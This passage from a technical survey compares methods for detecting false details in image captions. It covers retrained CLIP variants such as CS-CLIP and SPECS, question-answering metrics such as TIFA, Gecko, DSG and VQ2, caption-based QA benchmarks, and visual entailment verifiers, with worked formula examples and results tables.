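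After further training on about 16,000 images with wrong captions of the same kind, the same CLIP model got 82.5%. It did almost equally well (82.0%) on pictures of objects that don't occur in COCO, so the improvement wasn't limited to COCO's objects. But the wrong captions in the test were made the same way as those in training. The retrained model also seems to have a weakness of its own. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, observed that it tended to choose captions in which one object had replaced another. For a picture of a lady and two children with a tennis racquet in the street, it preferred "A lady and two dogs in the park playing with a frisbee". The original CLIP had chosen a caption that kept the children and the racquet but added a car and a chair.

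### Supervising the parts of a caption

Kargi and colleagues train on single claims as well as whole captions. To train their model, CS-CLIP (component-supervised CLIP), they split captions into entities and relations, as in the half-truth test, and pair each part, such as "a white fence", with a foil, meaning a version with one thing changed, such as "a red fence". For each training image, the procedure samples two parts with their foils and computes

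$$L_{I\to U} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{t\cos(v_i,\,u_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{t\cos(v_i,\,u_j)}+e^{t\cos(v_i,\,\tilde u_i)}}$$

B is the number of images in the batch, v_i is the vector of image i, u_i is the vector of a true part of its caption, and ũ_i is the vector of the foil. The sum over j covers the parts sampled for all the images in the batch. A mirrored loss, without foils, trains the model to pick the right image for each part. The unit loss is the average of these two losses, and the total loss is the NegCLIP loss plus half the unit loss.

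Suppose a photo has a cosine of 0.25 with both "a white fence" and "a red fence", and 0.10 with the parts from other images. With t = 100 and a batch of 128, the loss for this photo is log(2 + 127 × e⁻¹⁵), or about 0.69. If training lowers the cosine of "a red fence" to 0.20, the loss falls to log(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.007. The colour of the fence therefore affects the loss even if the rest of the caption would identify the photo.

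The table gives each model's accuracy on the half-truth test, in percent. In the last column, a true addition must also raise the score. FSC-CLIP, another retrained model, is included because its training captions came from CC3M.

| Model | COCO, errors by Qwen | COCO, errors by Mistral | CC3M, errors by Qwen | Both conditions (COCO, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0 | 28.6 | 36.1 | 18.9 |
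| NegCLIP | 53.8 | 45.2 | 55.3 | 32.2 |
| FSC-CLIP | 61.3 | 54.0 | 67.5 | 24.2 |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 58.2 |

CS-CLIP was trained on COCO captions with Qwen's foils, so its 76.4% comes from the setting closest to its training data. It keeps much of the gain on the other two sources, although FSC-CLIP is slightly ahead on CC3M. CS-CLIP scores lower on Mistral's errors, but probably not because it merely learned Qwen's style, since every model in the table does worse on them. A version trained on Mistral's foils also scored lower on Mistral's errors than the version trained on Qwen's.

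The last column is a better guide to how CS-CLIP would do as a metric. Three texts can come in six orders, so random scores would satisfy both conditions about 17% of the time. CS-CLIP satisfies them in 58.2% of cases, far more than any other model here. In about a quarter of the cases where it correctly marked down a false addition, though, the true addition didn't raise its score. On the other two sources, it satisfies both conditions in 50.4% and 42.2% of cases. The half-truth score can be misleading by itself. FSC-CLIP satisfies both conditions in only 24.2% of cases, because in most of its half-truth successes the true detail didn't raise its score.

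The foils seem to matter more than splitting the captions. Training on parts without foils gave 47.7% on the half-truth test, 29 points below the full method. When Kargi and colleagues put the same kinds of error into whole captions, accuracy on added relations was 82.7%, higher than CS-CLIP's 79.2%. Training on separate parts mainly helped with added entities, raising accuracy from 66.5% to 73.6%.

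Training used the unchecked foils, including those that happen to be true. A true foil trains the model to lower the score of a correct claim, so better foils might help further. The audit's estimate of a quarter is uncertain, because the auditing model agreed with people on only 55.8% of relations in a separate check.

CS-CLIP also lost some general ability. Its average accuracy at labelling photos fell from 63.6% to 59.9%, about the same drop as in other models retrained on COCO. Across 16 benchmarks of edited captions, it picked the right caption 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for CLIP. This 5.8-point gain is a more cautious estimate of the improvement than the 42-point gain on half-truths, which closely resemble the training foils.

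### Rewarding each true detail

*SPECS* starts from Long-CLIP and is designed for long captions. It treats a caption as a series of detail units, which are phrases that each add at least one new visual detail and fit grammatically after the text before them. For example, "with fringed edges" could be the next unit after "a cat lying under a blanket". A good metric should raise the caption's score slightly when this phrase is added, if the edges are fringed, and lower it slightly when "blanket" is wrongly changed to "jumper".

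Two specificity rates measure this. Let c be a caption up to some point, d₊ its true next detail, d₋ a wrong detail, and s the cosine with the image. Over N cases,

$$SR_{pos}=\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\left[s(c+d_+)>s(c)\right],\qquad SR_{neg}=\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\left[s(c+d_-)<s(c)\right]$$

where **1**[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed formula for the negative rate has the inequality reversed, but its text defines the rate as given here.)

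The training loss for true details is

$$L_{pos}=\frac{1}{N}\sum\max\left(0,\; s(c)-s(c+d_+)+\varepsilon\right)$$

The margin ε is the average amount by which true details raise the cosine in the current batch. If that average is 0.02, a detail that raises the cosine by only 0.005 adds 0.015 to the loss L_pos, and one that raises it by 0.03 adds nothing. Training therefore strengthens the effect of details that raise the cosine by less than average. A corresponding loss, L_neg, pushes wrong details to lower the cosine. The total loss is the ordinary contrastive loss plus 8 × L_pos plus 0.8 × L_neg.

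The table gives both rates in percent for SPEC (the resulting model) and several other models. The last column is Kendall's τ with the human ratings of long captions from DeCapBench. "Long-CLIP, retrained" is the model SPEC started from, before the two new losses.

| Model | True detail raised the score | Random detail lowered the score | τ with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6 | 68.3 | 0.17 |
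| SigLIP | 58.6 | 76.3 | not tested |
| NegCLIP | 55.0 | 78.8 | 0.06 |
| TripletCLIP | 53.3 | 70.2 | 0.09 |
| Long-CLIP, retrained | 58.6 | 77.0 | 0.15 |
| SPEC | 95.4 | 90.4 | 0.41 |

NegCLIP's score falls more often than CLIP's when the added detail is wrong, but also when it is true. Some of its apparent improvement therefore comes from a greater tendency to score longer texts lower. SPEC is the only model here that does much better than CLIP with both wrong and true details.

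However, the negative rate is a much easier test than half-truths, because its wrong details come from the captions of other images. The wrong details used in training were even easier to detect. Training worked best when 90% of them had their tokens scrambled, so that they would not fit the picture by accident. A model can learn to give scrambled phrases lower scores without using the image. High specificity rates are therefore weak evidence that SPEC would detect a wrong colour.

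SPECS's correlation with human judgments is more impressive. Its two new losses raised τ from 0.15 to 0.41, close to the 0.42 of FLEUR, a metric that prompts a vision-language model for a score. A metric that uses GPT-4o and human reference captions reached 0.53. SPECS needs about 0.028 trillion operations per caption, roughly twice as many as CLIPScore, while FLEUR needs more than 260 times as many as SPECS. Needing so much less compute than FLEUR is an advantage when scoring thousands of captions after every training run.

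The correlation may come more from rewarding detail than from catching errors, because the ratings are overall judgments and a score that rises with almost every true detail will favour thorough captions. SPEC's retrieval results suggest that some captions score high whatever the image. On 1,000 city scenes, it found the right image for a caption 69.8% of the time but the right caption for an image only 0.3% of the time. A bonus that depended only on the caption would produce this gap. It would not change how images rank for a given caption, but the captions with the largest bonus would outscore the right one on nearly every image.

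*SPECS* attributes the collapse to captions that are too similar to many images, and holds that this does not devalue the metric. That is reasonable if the metric only ranks captions of the same picture. The problem is bigger for anyone who flags every sentence below a fixed score, because a false sentence that is too similar to many images could still pass.

### Scoring nouns separately

F-CLIPScore, also by Oh and Hwang, needs no training. A parser finds the nouns in a caption, and the metric averages the CLIPScore of the whole caption s with the CLIPScores of its N nouns:

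$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Suppose the caption "a lady and two children in the street" has a CLIPScore of 0.70, and its three nouns score 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50 by themselves. The average of these four scores is 0.575. Adding "and a chair" might raise the whole caption's score to 0.72, but if "chair" scores only 0.35 by itself, the average of all five scores drops to 0.534.

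On OHD-Caps, this raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 22.6% to 62.2% for both COCO and Flickr30k pictures, and from 12.4% to 46.6% for the pictures with less familiar objects. Retraining on OHD-Caps still did much better, at 84% to 89%. The test also suits the metric unusually well, since three-quarters of its wrong captions contain an extra object. A wrong colour or position leaves the nouns unchanged, so it can only affect the score for the whole caption. Even the checkered flag might go undetected, because the noun "flag" could match the mural's blue, white and red background. A true mention of a small cup could also lower the average, just as the false chair did.

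Oh and Hwang's method leaves the image vectors unchanged, so the vectors must already have contained the object information that the new score uses. In 2025, they concluded that the vision encoder was already good enough to detect invented objects, disagreeing with Liu and colleagues, who had blamed the encoder. In the journal version, *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (Oh and Hwang, 2026), they say only that the encoder is "not necessarily a major limiting factor", and note that they mainly studied choices between prepared captions.

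*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP with LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP as its vision encoder. On a test of whether objects are present, LLaVA scored 91.3%, compared with 83.3% for CLIP's similarity score, so LLaVA evidently gets more out of the same encoder. But LLaVA uses the separate patch features, so its result doesn't show that the single pooled vector would be enough. None of this evidence concerns colours or positions.

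### From constructed errors to real captions

Retraining can improve a model's performance on constructed errors without making it better at judging captions written by other models. On DeCapBench, where vision-language models wrote the captions, scores from NegCLIP and TripletCLIP agreed with human ratings less than the original CLIP's did. Part of the reason is probably that both tend to lower a caption's score when details are added, even true ones, while people often prefer the more detailed caption. The 77-token limit doesn't explain the difference, because all three models share it.

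Unlike those ratings, sentence labels isolate errors. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to *AlignBench*, TripletCLIP had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.52, barely above chance, on sentences by recent captioners. It was the only repaired model tested, so CS-CLIP or SPEC might do better. Their results on wrong details come from errors that a program or a language model constructed.

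There are reasons to expect them to lose accuracy on real captions too. Language models wrote CS-CLIP's foils by changing short human captions, without seeing the pictures. Those captions mostly name the main things in view, not the finer details that captioners often get wrong. CS-CLIP and SPEC, in the versions described here, also keep the image encoder's coarse grid of 49 patches. If the encoder cannot resolve the 16 on the painted racing car, the model can learn little from a foil that moves the number from the front to the side.

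## TIFA: checking a text by questions and answers

A similarity score can miss a false clause because the whole text has to fit into one vector. TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering) turns the text into short questions, and a VQA model answers them from the image. Each answer that doesn't fit the text lowers the score. Hu, Liu and colleagues designed *TIFA* (2023) to test image generators, so they treated an unexpected answer as a fault in the picture. To check a caption, the procedure is the same, but an unexpected answer points to an error in the text.

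### From a text to a score

The language model GPT-3 writes the questions, imitating 15 worked examples that the researchers prepared by hand. It first lists the text's elements, which can be nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs or other phrases of up to three words. It puts each element into one of twelve categories: object, activity, animal or human, food, counting, colour, material, spatial relation, location, shape, other attribute, and "other". Then it writes two questions per element, one with the expected answer "yes" and one whose expected answer is the element itself, which the VQA model chooses from a list. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "Are there three dogs?" and "How many dogs are in the photo?", the second with the options 1, 2, 3 and 4.

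Some of GPT-3's expected answers don't follow from the text. TIFA filters these out with a second language model, UnifiedQA, which answers every question from the text alone, once with the list of options and once without. TIFA keeps a question if the first answer equals the expected one and the second shares enough words with it. In a manual check of 1,000 questions that had passed this filter, only 7 were unreasonable.

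The VQA model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of expected answers:

$$\text{faithfulness}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[A_i^{\text{VQA}} = A_i\right]$$

T is the text, I the image and N the number of questions. A_i is the expected answer to question i, and the term in the sum is 1 if the VQA model gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

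One of Hu and colleagues' examples is "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean". GPT-3 extracts six elements and generates twelve questions. The filter removes two, including "What type of place is this?", whose expected answer is "ocean" although "beach" would be just as good. For one generated picture, the VQA model answers that the dog isn't standing, isn't wet and is dry. Seven of the ten answers match the expected ones, so the score is 0.7. Two of the three mismatches are about wetness and only one is about standing, because the filter removed the other question about standing.

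The same steps work on the mural caption. Take a simplified version of its sentence about the flag: "The mural has a blue, white and red background and a checkered flag." TIFA might produce these questions:

| Element | Yes-or-no question | Question with the element as its answer | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mural | Is there a mural? | What is behind the car? | 2 of 2 |
| blue, white, red (three elements) | Is part of the background blue? (and so on) | Which colour is next to the white? (and so on) | 6 of 6 |
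| checkered flag | Is there a checkered flag? | What kind of flag is in the mural? | 0 of 2 |

If the VQA model makes no mistakes, the score is 8/10, or 0.8. The list of answers also shows that both failures concern the flag.

Writing questions from the whole caption has another advantage over scoring each sentence separately. The language model is given the earlier sentences, so it can turn "The number 16 is on its side" into a question that names the racing car.

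### The validation in 2023

Hu and colleagues tested TIFA on 800 images that five generators made from 160 prompts. Two people rated from 1 to 5 how well each image matched its prompt. TIFA's Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Metrics that caption the image and then compare the caption with the prompt reached 0.34 at best. The comparison slightly favoured TIFA, because the raters were told to consider how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts.

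*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collected new ratings for the same prompts. TIFA again did better than CLIPScore, but by a smaller margin. Its correlation with these ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 depending on the VQA model, compared with 0.28 for CLIPScore.

The original tests used five VQA models that are now old. The best, mPLUG, answered 84.5% of 1,029 questions correctly, judged against human answers, and the worst answered 76.1%. mPLUG took about 1.6 seconds per image, which Hu and colleagues considered acceptable for benchmarks but too slow for filtering the billions of web images used in training.

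The texts were also short. The average prompt in TIFA's full benchmark of 4,081 has 10.5 words and 6.3 questions. At the same rate, a 67-word caption would get 40 questions and take about ten seconds.

### Why length hurts an averaged score

Suppose a VQA model answers 84.5% of questions correctly, its mistakes are independent of each other, and it errs equally often on true and false claims. A question about a true element then gets the expected answer with a probability of 0.845, and a question about a false element gets it with a probability of 0.155. If one element in the text is false and has two questions, the expected score falls by

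$$\frac{2 \times (0.845 - 0.155)}{N} = \frac{1.38}{N}$$

The score also varies by chance, because the VQA model's mistakes fall differently from text to text. The standard deviation of this noise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.845 \times 0.155}{N}} \approx \frac{0.362}{\sqrt{N}}$$

| Questions | Expected drop from one false element | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.035 | 0.057 |

With six questions, a correct text would outscore a text with one false element about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. With 40 questions, that would fall to about two thirds. The score drop caused by the false element shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of questions, but the noise from the VQA model's mistakes shrinks only as 1/√N, so the noise exceeds the drop beyond about 15 questions. If the VQA model made no mistakes, a correct text would always score 1 and a text with an error would always score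 less, whatever its length.

A better VQA model therefore helps a lot. At 95% accuracy, the drop for 40 questions is 0.045 and the noise is 0.034, and the noise exceeds the drop only above about 68 questions. But a caption of a little over a hundred words would produce that many questions.

Looking at the individual answers instead of the average avoids the dilution, but mPLUG's mistakes remain. With 40 questions and 84.5% accuracy, the 38 questions about true elements produce about six unexpected answers, and the two about the false element produce about 1.7. Someone checking the caption would have to go through seven or eight unexpected answers to find one error. Hu and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the unexpected answers were mPLUG's mistakes, but they tested images in which many details were wrong, and the share is bound to be higher for a mostly correct caption.

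The 84.5% figure may be roughly right for longer texts too. Cho and colleagues included paragraph captions, though only up to 200 characters long, and the answers from Google's VQA model PaLI matched people's on 86.4% of the questions about them. The other two assumptions are less realistic. A model that misses a small object will probably get both questions about it wrong, which adds noise, and VQA models are more likely to answer "yes" to a false claim than "no" to a true one.

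### Claims without a question

TIFA cannot detect an error in a claim that none of its questions cover. If GPT-3 generates no question about where the 16 is, a caption that puts it on the side of the racing car scores as well as one that puts it on the front. The filter only removes questions, so it can't add the missing one. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* that language models often generate questions about some parts of a detailed text and skip others. They also found questions about things the text doesn't mention.

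The Gecko metric writes its questions in two steps. A language model first numbers the words that an image could confirm. In "A red colored dog", it marks "red colored" as 1 and "dog" as 2. It then writes a question for each number, so it can't skip a marked claim. Another model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, removes questions that the caption doesn't support.

Gecko also changes how answers count. If the VQA model gives "yes" a score of 0.55 and "no" a score of 0.45, TIFA treats the answer as a definite yes. Gecko divides the expected answer's score by the total for all answers, so this question contributes 0.55. (The paper calls these scores negative log-likelihoods, which would reward unlikely answers, but its explanation only makes sense for probabilities.)

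Wiles and colleagues added the three changes to TIFA one at a time and measured its Pearson correlation with human judgments. They used 1,000 prompts from existing datasets, 175 of them longer than 200 characters. In one set of judgments, people went through the prompt word by word, and in the other they gave a single rating.

| Version | Word-by-word judgments | Single rating |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.21 | 0.32 |
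| + a question for every marked word | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| + graded answers | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| + removal of invented questions | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Better coverage helped more with the word-by-word judgments, perhaps because a rater who gives a single rating can overlook the same details that TIFA skips. With the same language model and VQA model, Gecko still had a higher Spearman correlation than TIFA on TIFA's own 160 prompts (0.64 versus 0.43), so its advantage was not due to stronger models. VQAScore, which puts the whole text into a single yes-or-no question, came close to Gecko when both used the same stronger model.

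TIFA also did worse than CLIP on one of these tests, in which people chose between two images made from the same prompt. TIFA agreed with their choice 41.7% of the time, CLIP's similarity score 54.4% and Gecko 62.1%. Ties may have lowered TIFA's result, since two images often get the same number of expected answers out of six.

Covering a long caption completely adds questions about true claims, and each one makes a false claim count for less in the average. Accurate answers therefore matter even more for Gecko than for TIFA.

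### Details of an object that isn't there

The question "What kind of flag is in the mural?" assumes that the mural contains a flag. People answering TIFA's multiple-choice questions could choose "None of the above", but the VQA models had to pick one of the listed answers. A model could therefore correctly answer that there is no checkered flag in one question and still choose "checkered" in the next.

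Cho and colleagues found such contradictions in yes-or-no questions too. For a picture generated from "A car playing soccer", the VQA model answered that there was no car but also that the car was playing soccer. Their remedy is the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose theory of meaning inspired it. A language model breaks the text into the smallest claims that can be true or false by themselves. Each claim says that something exists, that it has some attribute, that it stands in some relation to something else, or that the whole image has some property, such as bright lighting. The language model then turns each claim into a yes-or-no question and records which claims depend on others. The flag sentence would include these:

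1. There is a mural.
2. There is a flag.
3. The flag is checkered (depends on 2).
4. The flag is in the mural (depends on 1 and 2).

If the answer to the second question is "no", DSG counts the third and fourth as "no" as well, whatever the VQA model would have answered. The caption then loses a point for every detail it gives about an invented object. This makes the error stand out more in a long caption, which may also say that an invented dog has a red collar and is beside a bench. But if the VQA model overlooks a real dog, all the true claims about that dog fail too.

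The dependencies raised PaLI's agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8%. Its correlation with overall ratings, the test researchers usually report, hardly changed, rising from 0.570 to 0.571. A metric can thus become much better at judging single claims without visibly improving on that test.

DSG also removes duplicate questions. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" check the same fact, so asking both counts it twice. In a sample of 30 prompts, Cho and colleagues judged 65.4% of TIFA's questions to be unique, compared with 97.5% of DSG's. Whether DSG's scores match human ratings better than TIFA's depends on the VQA model. With PaLI, the correlation was 0.57 for DSG and 0.43 for TIFA, but with InstructBLIP, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.46 to 0.44.

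DSG handles negation poorly. For a prompt that required no cars, it generated questions about whether cars were present. Wiles and colleagues report that DSG scored all four generated images 0.25, while people who judged the prompt word by word found every image correct. Gecko scored them above 0.9. Captions also contain negations, such as a statement that no people are visible.

### Which object is red?

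Splitting a text into questions can lose the link between an attribute and its object. Suppose a caption describes a red dog on a black sofa, but in the image the dog is black and the sofa is red. The questions "Is there a dog?", "Is there a sofa?" and "Is there something red?" would all get the expected answer. DSG avoids this by naming the object in every question about an attribute, as in "Is the dog red?". But the VQA model may still answer "yes" because the sofa is red.

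Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *T2I-FineEval* that, for this reason, metrics which ask only about the whole image risk missing attributes and spatial relations. Their method divides the image as well as the text. An object detector draws a box around each object, and the method then merges pairs of boxes into regions that might show a relation. The VQA model answers each question about a single object for every object box, and each question about a relation for every merged box. The highest probability of "yes" becomes the question's score. The model answers general questions from the whole image, and the final score is the average of the scores for the parts and for the whole.

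The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings over images from six generators. DA-Score is the most useful comparison because it used the same VQA model, but with questions only about the whole image.

| What the prompt tests | TIFA | DA-Score | T2I-FineEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Shape | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Texture | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spatial relation | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
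| Other relation | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Complex prompt | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Dividing the image helped with colours, shapes and spatial relations but not with the other three categories. For spatial relations, a metric that used an object detector directly did even better, at 0.50.

Taking the highest score over all boxes may be a poor way to find errors. A box around the sofa probably includes part of the dog, and one confident "yes" for that box is enough to hide the mistake. This has more chances to happen in images with more objects. An ordinary object detector may also not draw a box around details such as painted numbers, so the 16 on the racing car could remain a small part of a large region.

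### Too many yeses

A VQA model that answers "yes" too often makes false captions look true. When Cho and colleagues scored images from three generators, PaLI's answers gave average scores between 80% and 84%, while people's answers to the same questions gave 59% to 66%. Part of this gap comes from questions that people also find hard, such as whether a city is "highly detailed". PaLI failed more clearly on questions about text in the image. It almost always answered that the text matched the prompt as long as there was some text, and it agreed with people on only 13.7% of these questions.

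This would probably affect the mural caption's score. "Is the number 16 on the side of the car?" mentions a car and a number that are both in the image, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will very likely do so. The model may also guess from context that a picture of motor racing includes a checkered flag. If it guesses this for both questions about the flag, the score rises from 0.8 to 1.

*What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) introduces VQ2, which uses the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself. VQ2 first picks out phrases in the text that could be answers, such as "checkered", and generates a question for each. A text-only model tries to answer each question from the text, and VQ2 drops the question if the answer doesn't match the phrase. It then combines each remaining question and its answer into a clumsy yes-or-no question, such as "Is checkered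 true for what kind of flag is in the mural in this image?". PaLI's probability of "yes" is the score for that claim, and the average over all claims is the score for the text.

Suppose PaLI gives a true claim a probability of 0.97 and a false one 0.80. TIFA would count both as "yes", while VQ2 gives the false claim a lower score. A bias toward "yes" therefore does less harm in VQ2, as long as false claims still get lower probabilities than true ones. The table gives the ROC-AUC for telling matching from mismatched texts. The first three rows use generated images, and the last two use real photographs.

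| Test set | CLIP | TIFA | VQ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| EditBench | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Images generated from COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Winoground | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| COCO photos with altered captions | 0.71 | not tested | 0.87 |

The test in the last row is the closest to checking a caption. A language model made the captions false by changing a detail, such as "knife" to "spoon", and people verified the results. The probabilities may not explain all of VQ2's lead over TIFA, because the two metrics also used different models and different questions. On Winoground, TIFA scored the right caption higher for both images in only 19% of examples, below the 25% expected from random scores. VQ2 did so in 47%.

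Yarom and colleagues also used the lowest-scoring question to locate the error. For the altered COCO captions, three of the researchers judged that this question identified the main mismatch in 88% of cases. Locating the error this way should be harder in a paragraph, where the lowest score may well belong to a true claim about something small.

### Answering from the caption instead

TIFA takes its questions from the text and its answers from the image, while some recent benchmarks do the reverse. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, roughly 50 for each. A language model answers them from the caption, without seeing the image. This removes the VQA model's mistakes from the scoring, but it works only for images that already have questions. It can therefore compare captioners but can't check the caption of a new photo.

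Three models wrote the questions from the images, following lists of information people might need. To make sure the questions depended on the image, Yang and colleagues had a text-only model attempt each question ten times without the image or caption, and discarded the ones it answered correctly too often. Two vision-language models then checked the answers, and people settled the disputed cases.

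The reader, meaning the model that answers from the caption, can choose "Cannot answer from the caption" for every question except yes-or-no ones. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. For a question with K options, "cannot answer" scores

$$\frac{1}{K} + 0.05$$

With four options this is 0.30, slightly above the average score for a random guess. Yang and colleagues intended the rule to favour precise captions over those with invented detail, but the penalty is mild. Suppose a captioner has a 40% chance of getting a detail right. Including the detail scores 0.40 on average and omitting it scores 0.30, so the captioner does better by including a detail that is probably false. The overall accuracy in *CapProbe* is even less strict, because it penalises a false statement no more than an omission.

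Both benchmarks can catch a wrong detail if they include a question about it. "Where on the racing car is the number 16?" would expose the error in the mural caption, since the reader would choose "side" when the right answer is "front". No VQA model has to read the small number during scoring. The benchmarks also catch omissions, which TIFA cannot detect because its questions cover only what the text mentions.

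Invented objects are harder to catch, because questions about an image's contents rarely mention objects that are absent. *CapProbe* divides each image into about five regions and writes its questions about those. A nonexistent flag isn't in any region, so the caption could mention it without affecting any answer. *CaptionQA* does better, since 17% of its questions about everyday photographs test for hallucination, including questions about objects that would be likely in the scene but are absent. A question about a checkered flag would fit that category, but someone has to think of it before seeing the caption.

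This limits what the benchmarks can show about very long captions. When Yang and colleagues asked models for a detailed description instead of a very short one, the average length rose from 21 to 317 words and the score by about 34 points. Asking for an even longer caption brought the average to 471 words but added only 0.35 points. The score would be much the same whether the extra 154 words contained correct details that no question covers, repetition or invention.

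*CapProbe* shows a similar limitation. Across 13 captioners, the share of questions that the reader could answer ranged from 36% to 74%, but its accuracy on those questions stayed between 92.7% and 94.5%. GPT-4o's captions led to the highest accuracy but let the reader answer the fewest questions. The benchmark therefore separates captioners almost entirely by how much they mention. The captioners may be about equally accurate on the facts it covers, but the reader's own mistakes make small differences hard to interpret. Even with no caption, the reader in *CaptionQA* chose "cannot answer" only 92.6% of the time and otherwise picked an answer.

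## Verifiers that judge whether the image supports each statement

TIFA can catch a false claim only if one of its questions covers that claim. An entailment verifier doesn't need generated questions. It takes an image and a statement, such as "There is a checkered flag in the mural", and judges whether the image supports it. Researchers adapted this task, called visual entailment, from an older one that compares two texts.

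### From sentence pairs to pictures

In textual entailment, a model gets two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning* (2018) replaced the premise with a photograph. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) defines the three possible labels:

- Entailment: the image gives enough evidence to conclude that the statement is true.
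- Contradiction: the image gives enough evidence to conclude that it is false.
- Neutral: the image settles the matter neither way.

For the photo of the car and the mural, "A car is parked in front of a mural" is an entailment, "The mural shows a sailing boat" is a contradiction, and "The car belongs to the painter" is neutral.

The first large dataset, SNLI-VE, reuses SNLI, an existing collection of sentence pairs. *Visual Entailment* (2019) explains that SNLI's premises were captions from Flickr30k, and that crowd workers had written hypotheses of all three kinds for each caption. SNLI-VE replaces each caption with its photo and keeps the workers' labels. This produced about 565,000 labelled pairs, according to the counts in *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019), with almost equal numbers of each label.

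The shortcut made many of the neutral labels wrong, because a photo shows more than its caption mentions. Given only the caption "A man plays a guitar", the statement "The man is sitting" is neutral. If the photo shows him standing, the correct label is contradiction. The 2018 paper had warned that this could happen. *e-SNLI-VE* checked 150 neutral examples by hand and found 30.6% of the labels wrong, and *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) cites a figure of 39%. The same problem affects any metric that checks a new caption against a human caption without using the image.

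Yarom and colleagues reduced the three labels to two. They count a text as aligned only if the image shows every detail in it correctly, so neutral and contradiction both become "not aligned". This suits caption checking, where an unsupported detail is also an error. It also makes some of SNLI-VE's mistakes harmless, since mislabeling a contradiction as neutral no longer changes the result, but a neutral label for something the photo does show is still wrong.

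Their benchmark, SeeTRUE, has 31,855 image-text pairs from seven datasets, and more than half come from SNLI-VE. The rest include generated images, machine-written texts and Winoground's reordered captions. For the four datasets that lacked reliable labels, three crowd workers judged each pair. All three agreed in 80% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, far above the 0.28 for sentences from long captions in *AlignBench*, perhaps because most of SeeTRUE's texts are short and make only a few claims.

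Yarom and colleagues also trained verifiers by fine-tuning two existing vision-language models, BLIP-2 and PaLI, on about 110,000 labelled image-text pairs. Some 40,000 pairs came from SNLI-VE and 44,000 from COCO photos with true or altered captions. Most of the rest used generated images. For each pair, the models learned to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Does this image entail the description: ...?" The verifier's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

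### What changes inside the model

CLIPScore compresses the image and the text into one vector each before it compares them. A verifier keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image and passes all of them to a language model, along with the tokens of the statement. The language model can then relate individual words to individual parts of the picture through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, a token i collects information from the tokens and patches j that it has access to:

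$$\text{collected}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The model computes the vector q_i from token i, and the vectors k_j and v_j from each token or patch j. q_i and k_j each have length d. The weights w_ij add up to 1.

Suppose the statement is "a red dog on a black sofa", but the photo shows a black dog on a red sofa. If the exponents for the word "dog" are 3 for a patch with the dog, 1 for a patch with the sofa and 0 for a patch of wall, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The vector for "dog" then draws mostly on the dog's patch, including its black colour, and a later layer can compare this with the word "red". Attention in real models rarely separates objects this clearly, but CLIPScore has no step that could make this comparison.

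The training labels change as well. In contrastive training, the wrong captions belong to other images, so the model can usually reject them from the gist. A verifier's training includes statements that people have labelled as false for the image it is shown. The loss is −log P(yes) for a supported statement and −log P(no) for an unsupported one. If the verifier gives the unsupported statement "The 16 is on the side of the racing car" a 0.8 probability of "yes", the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If that probability drops to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. In the earlier example, mixing up the colours of the dog and the sofa left CLIP's loss at only 0.00007.

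These verifiers can use much the same image encoders as similarity metrics. VNLI-Critique uses a SigLIP encoder, and some of the models behind VQAScore use CLIP's. The verifiers add a language model that has access to the separate image patches and relates them to the words.

### VQAScore: one question for the whole text

Lin and colleagues turn a text into a question with a fixed template. For the text "The moon is over the cow", the question begins "Does this figure show" and then quotes the text, followed by an instruction to reply with yes or no. The score is the probability that a VQA model answers "Yes":

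$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid i,\,q(t))$$

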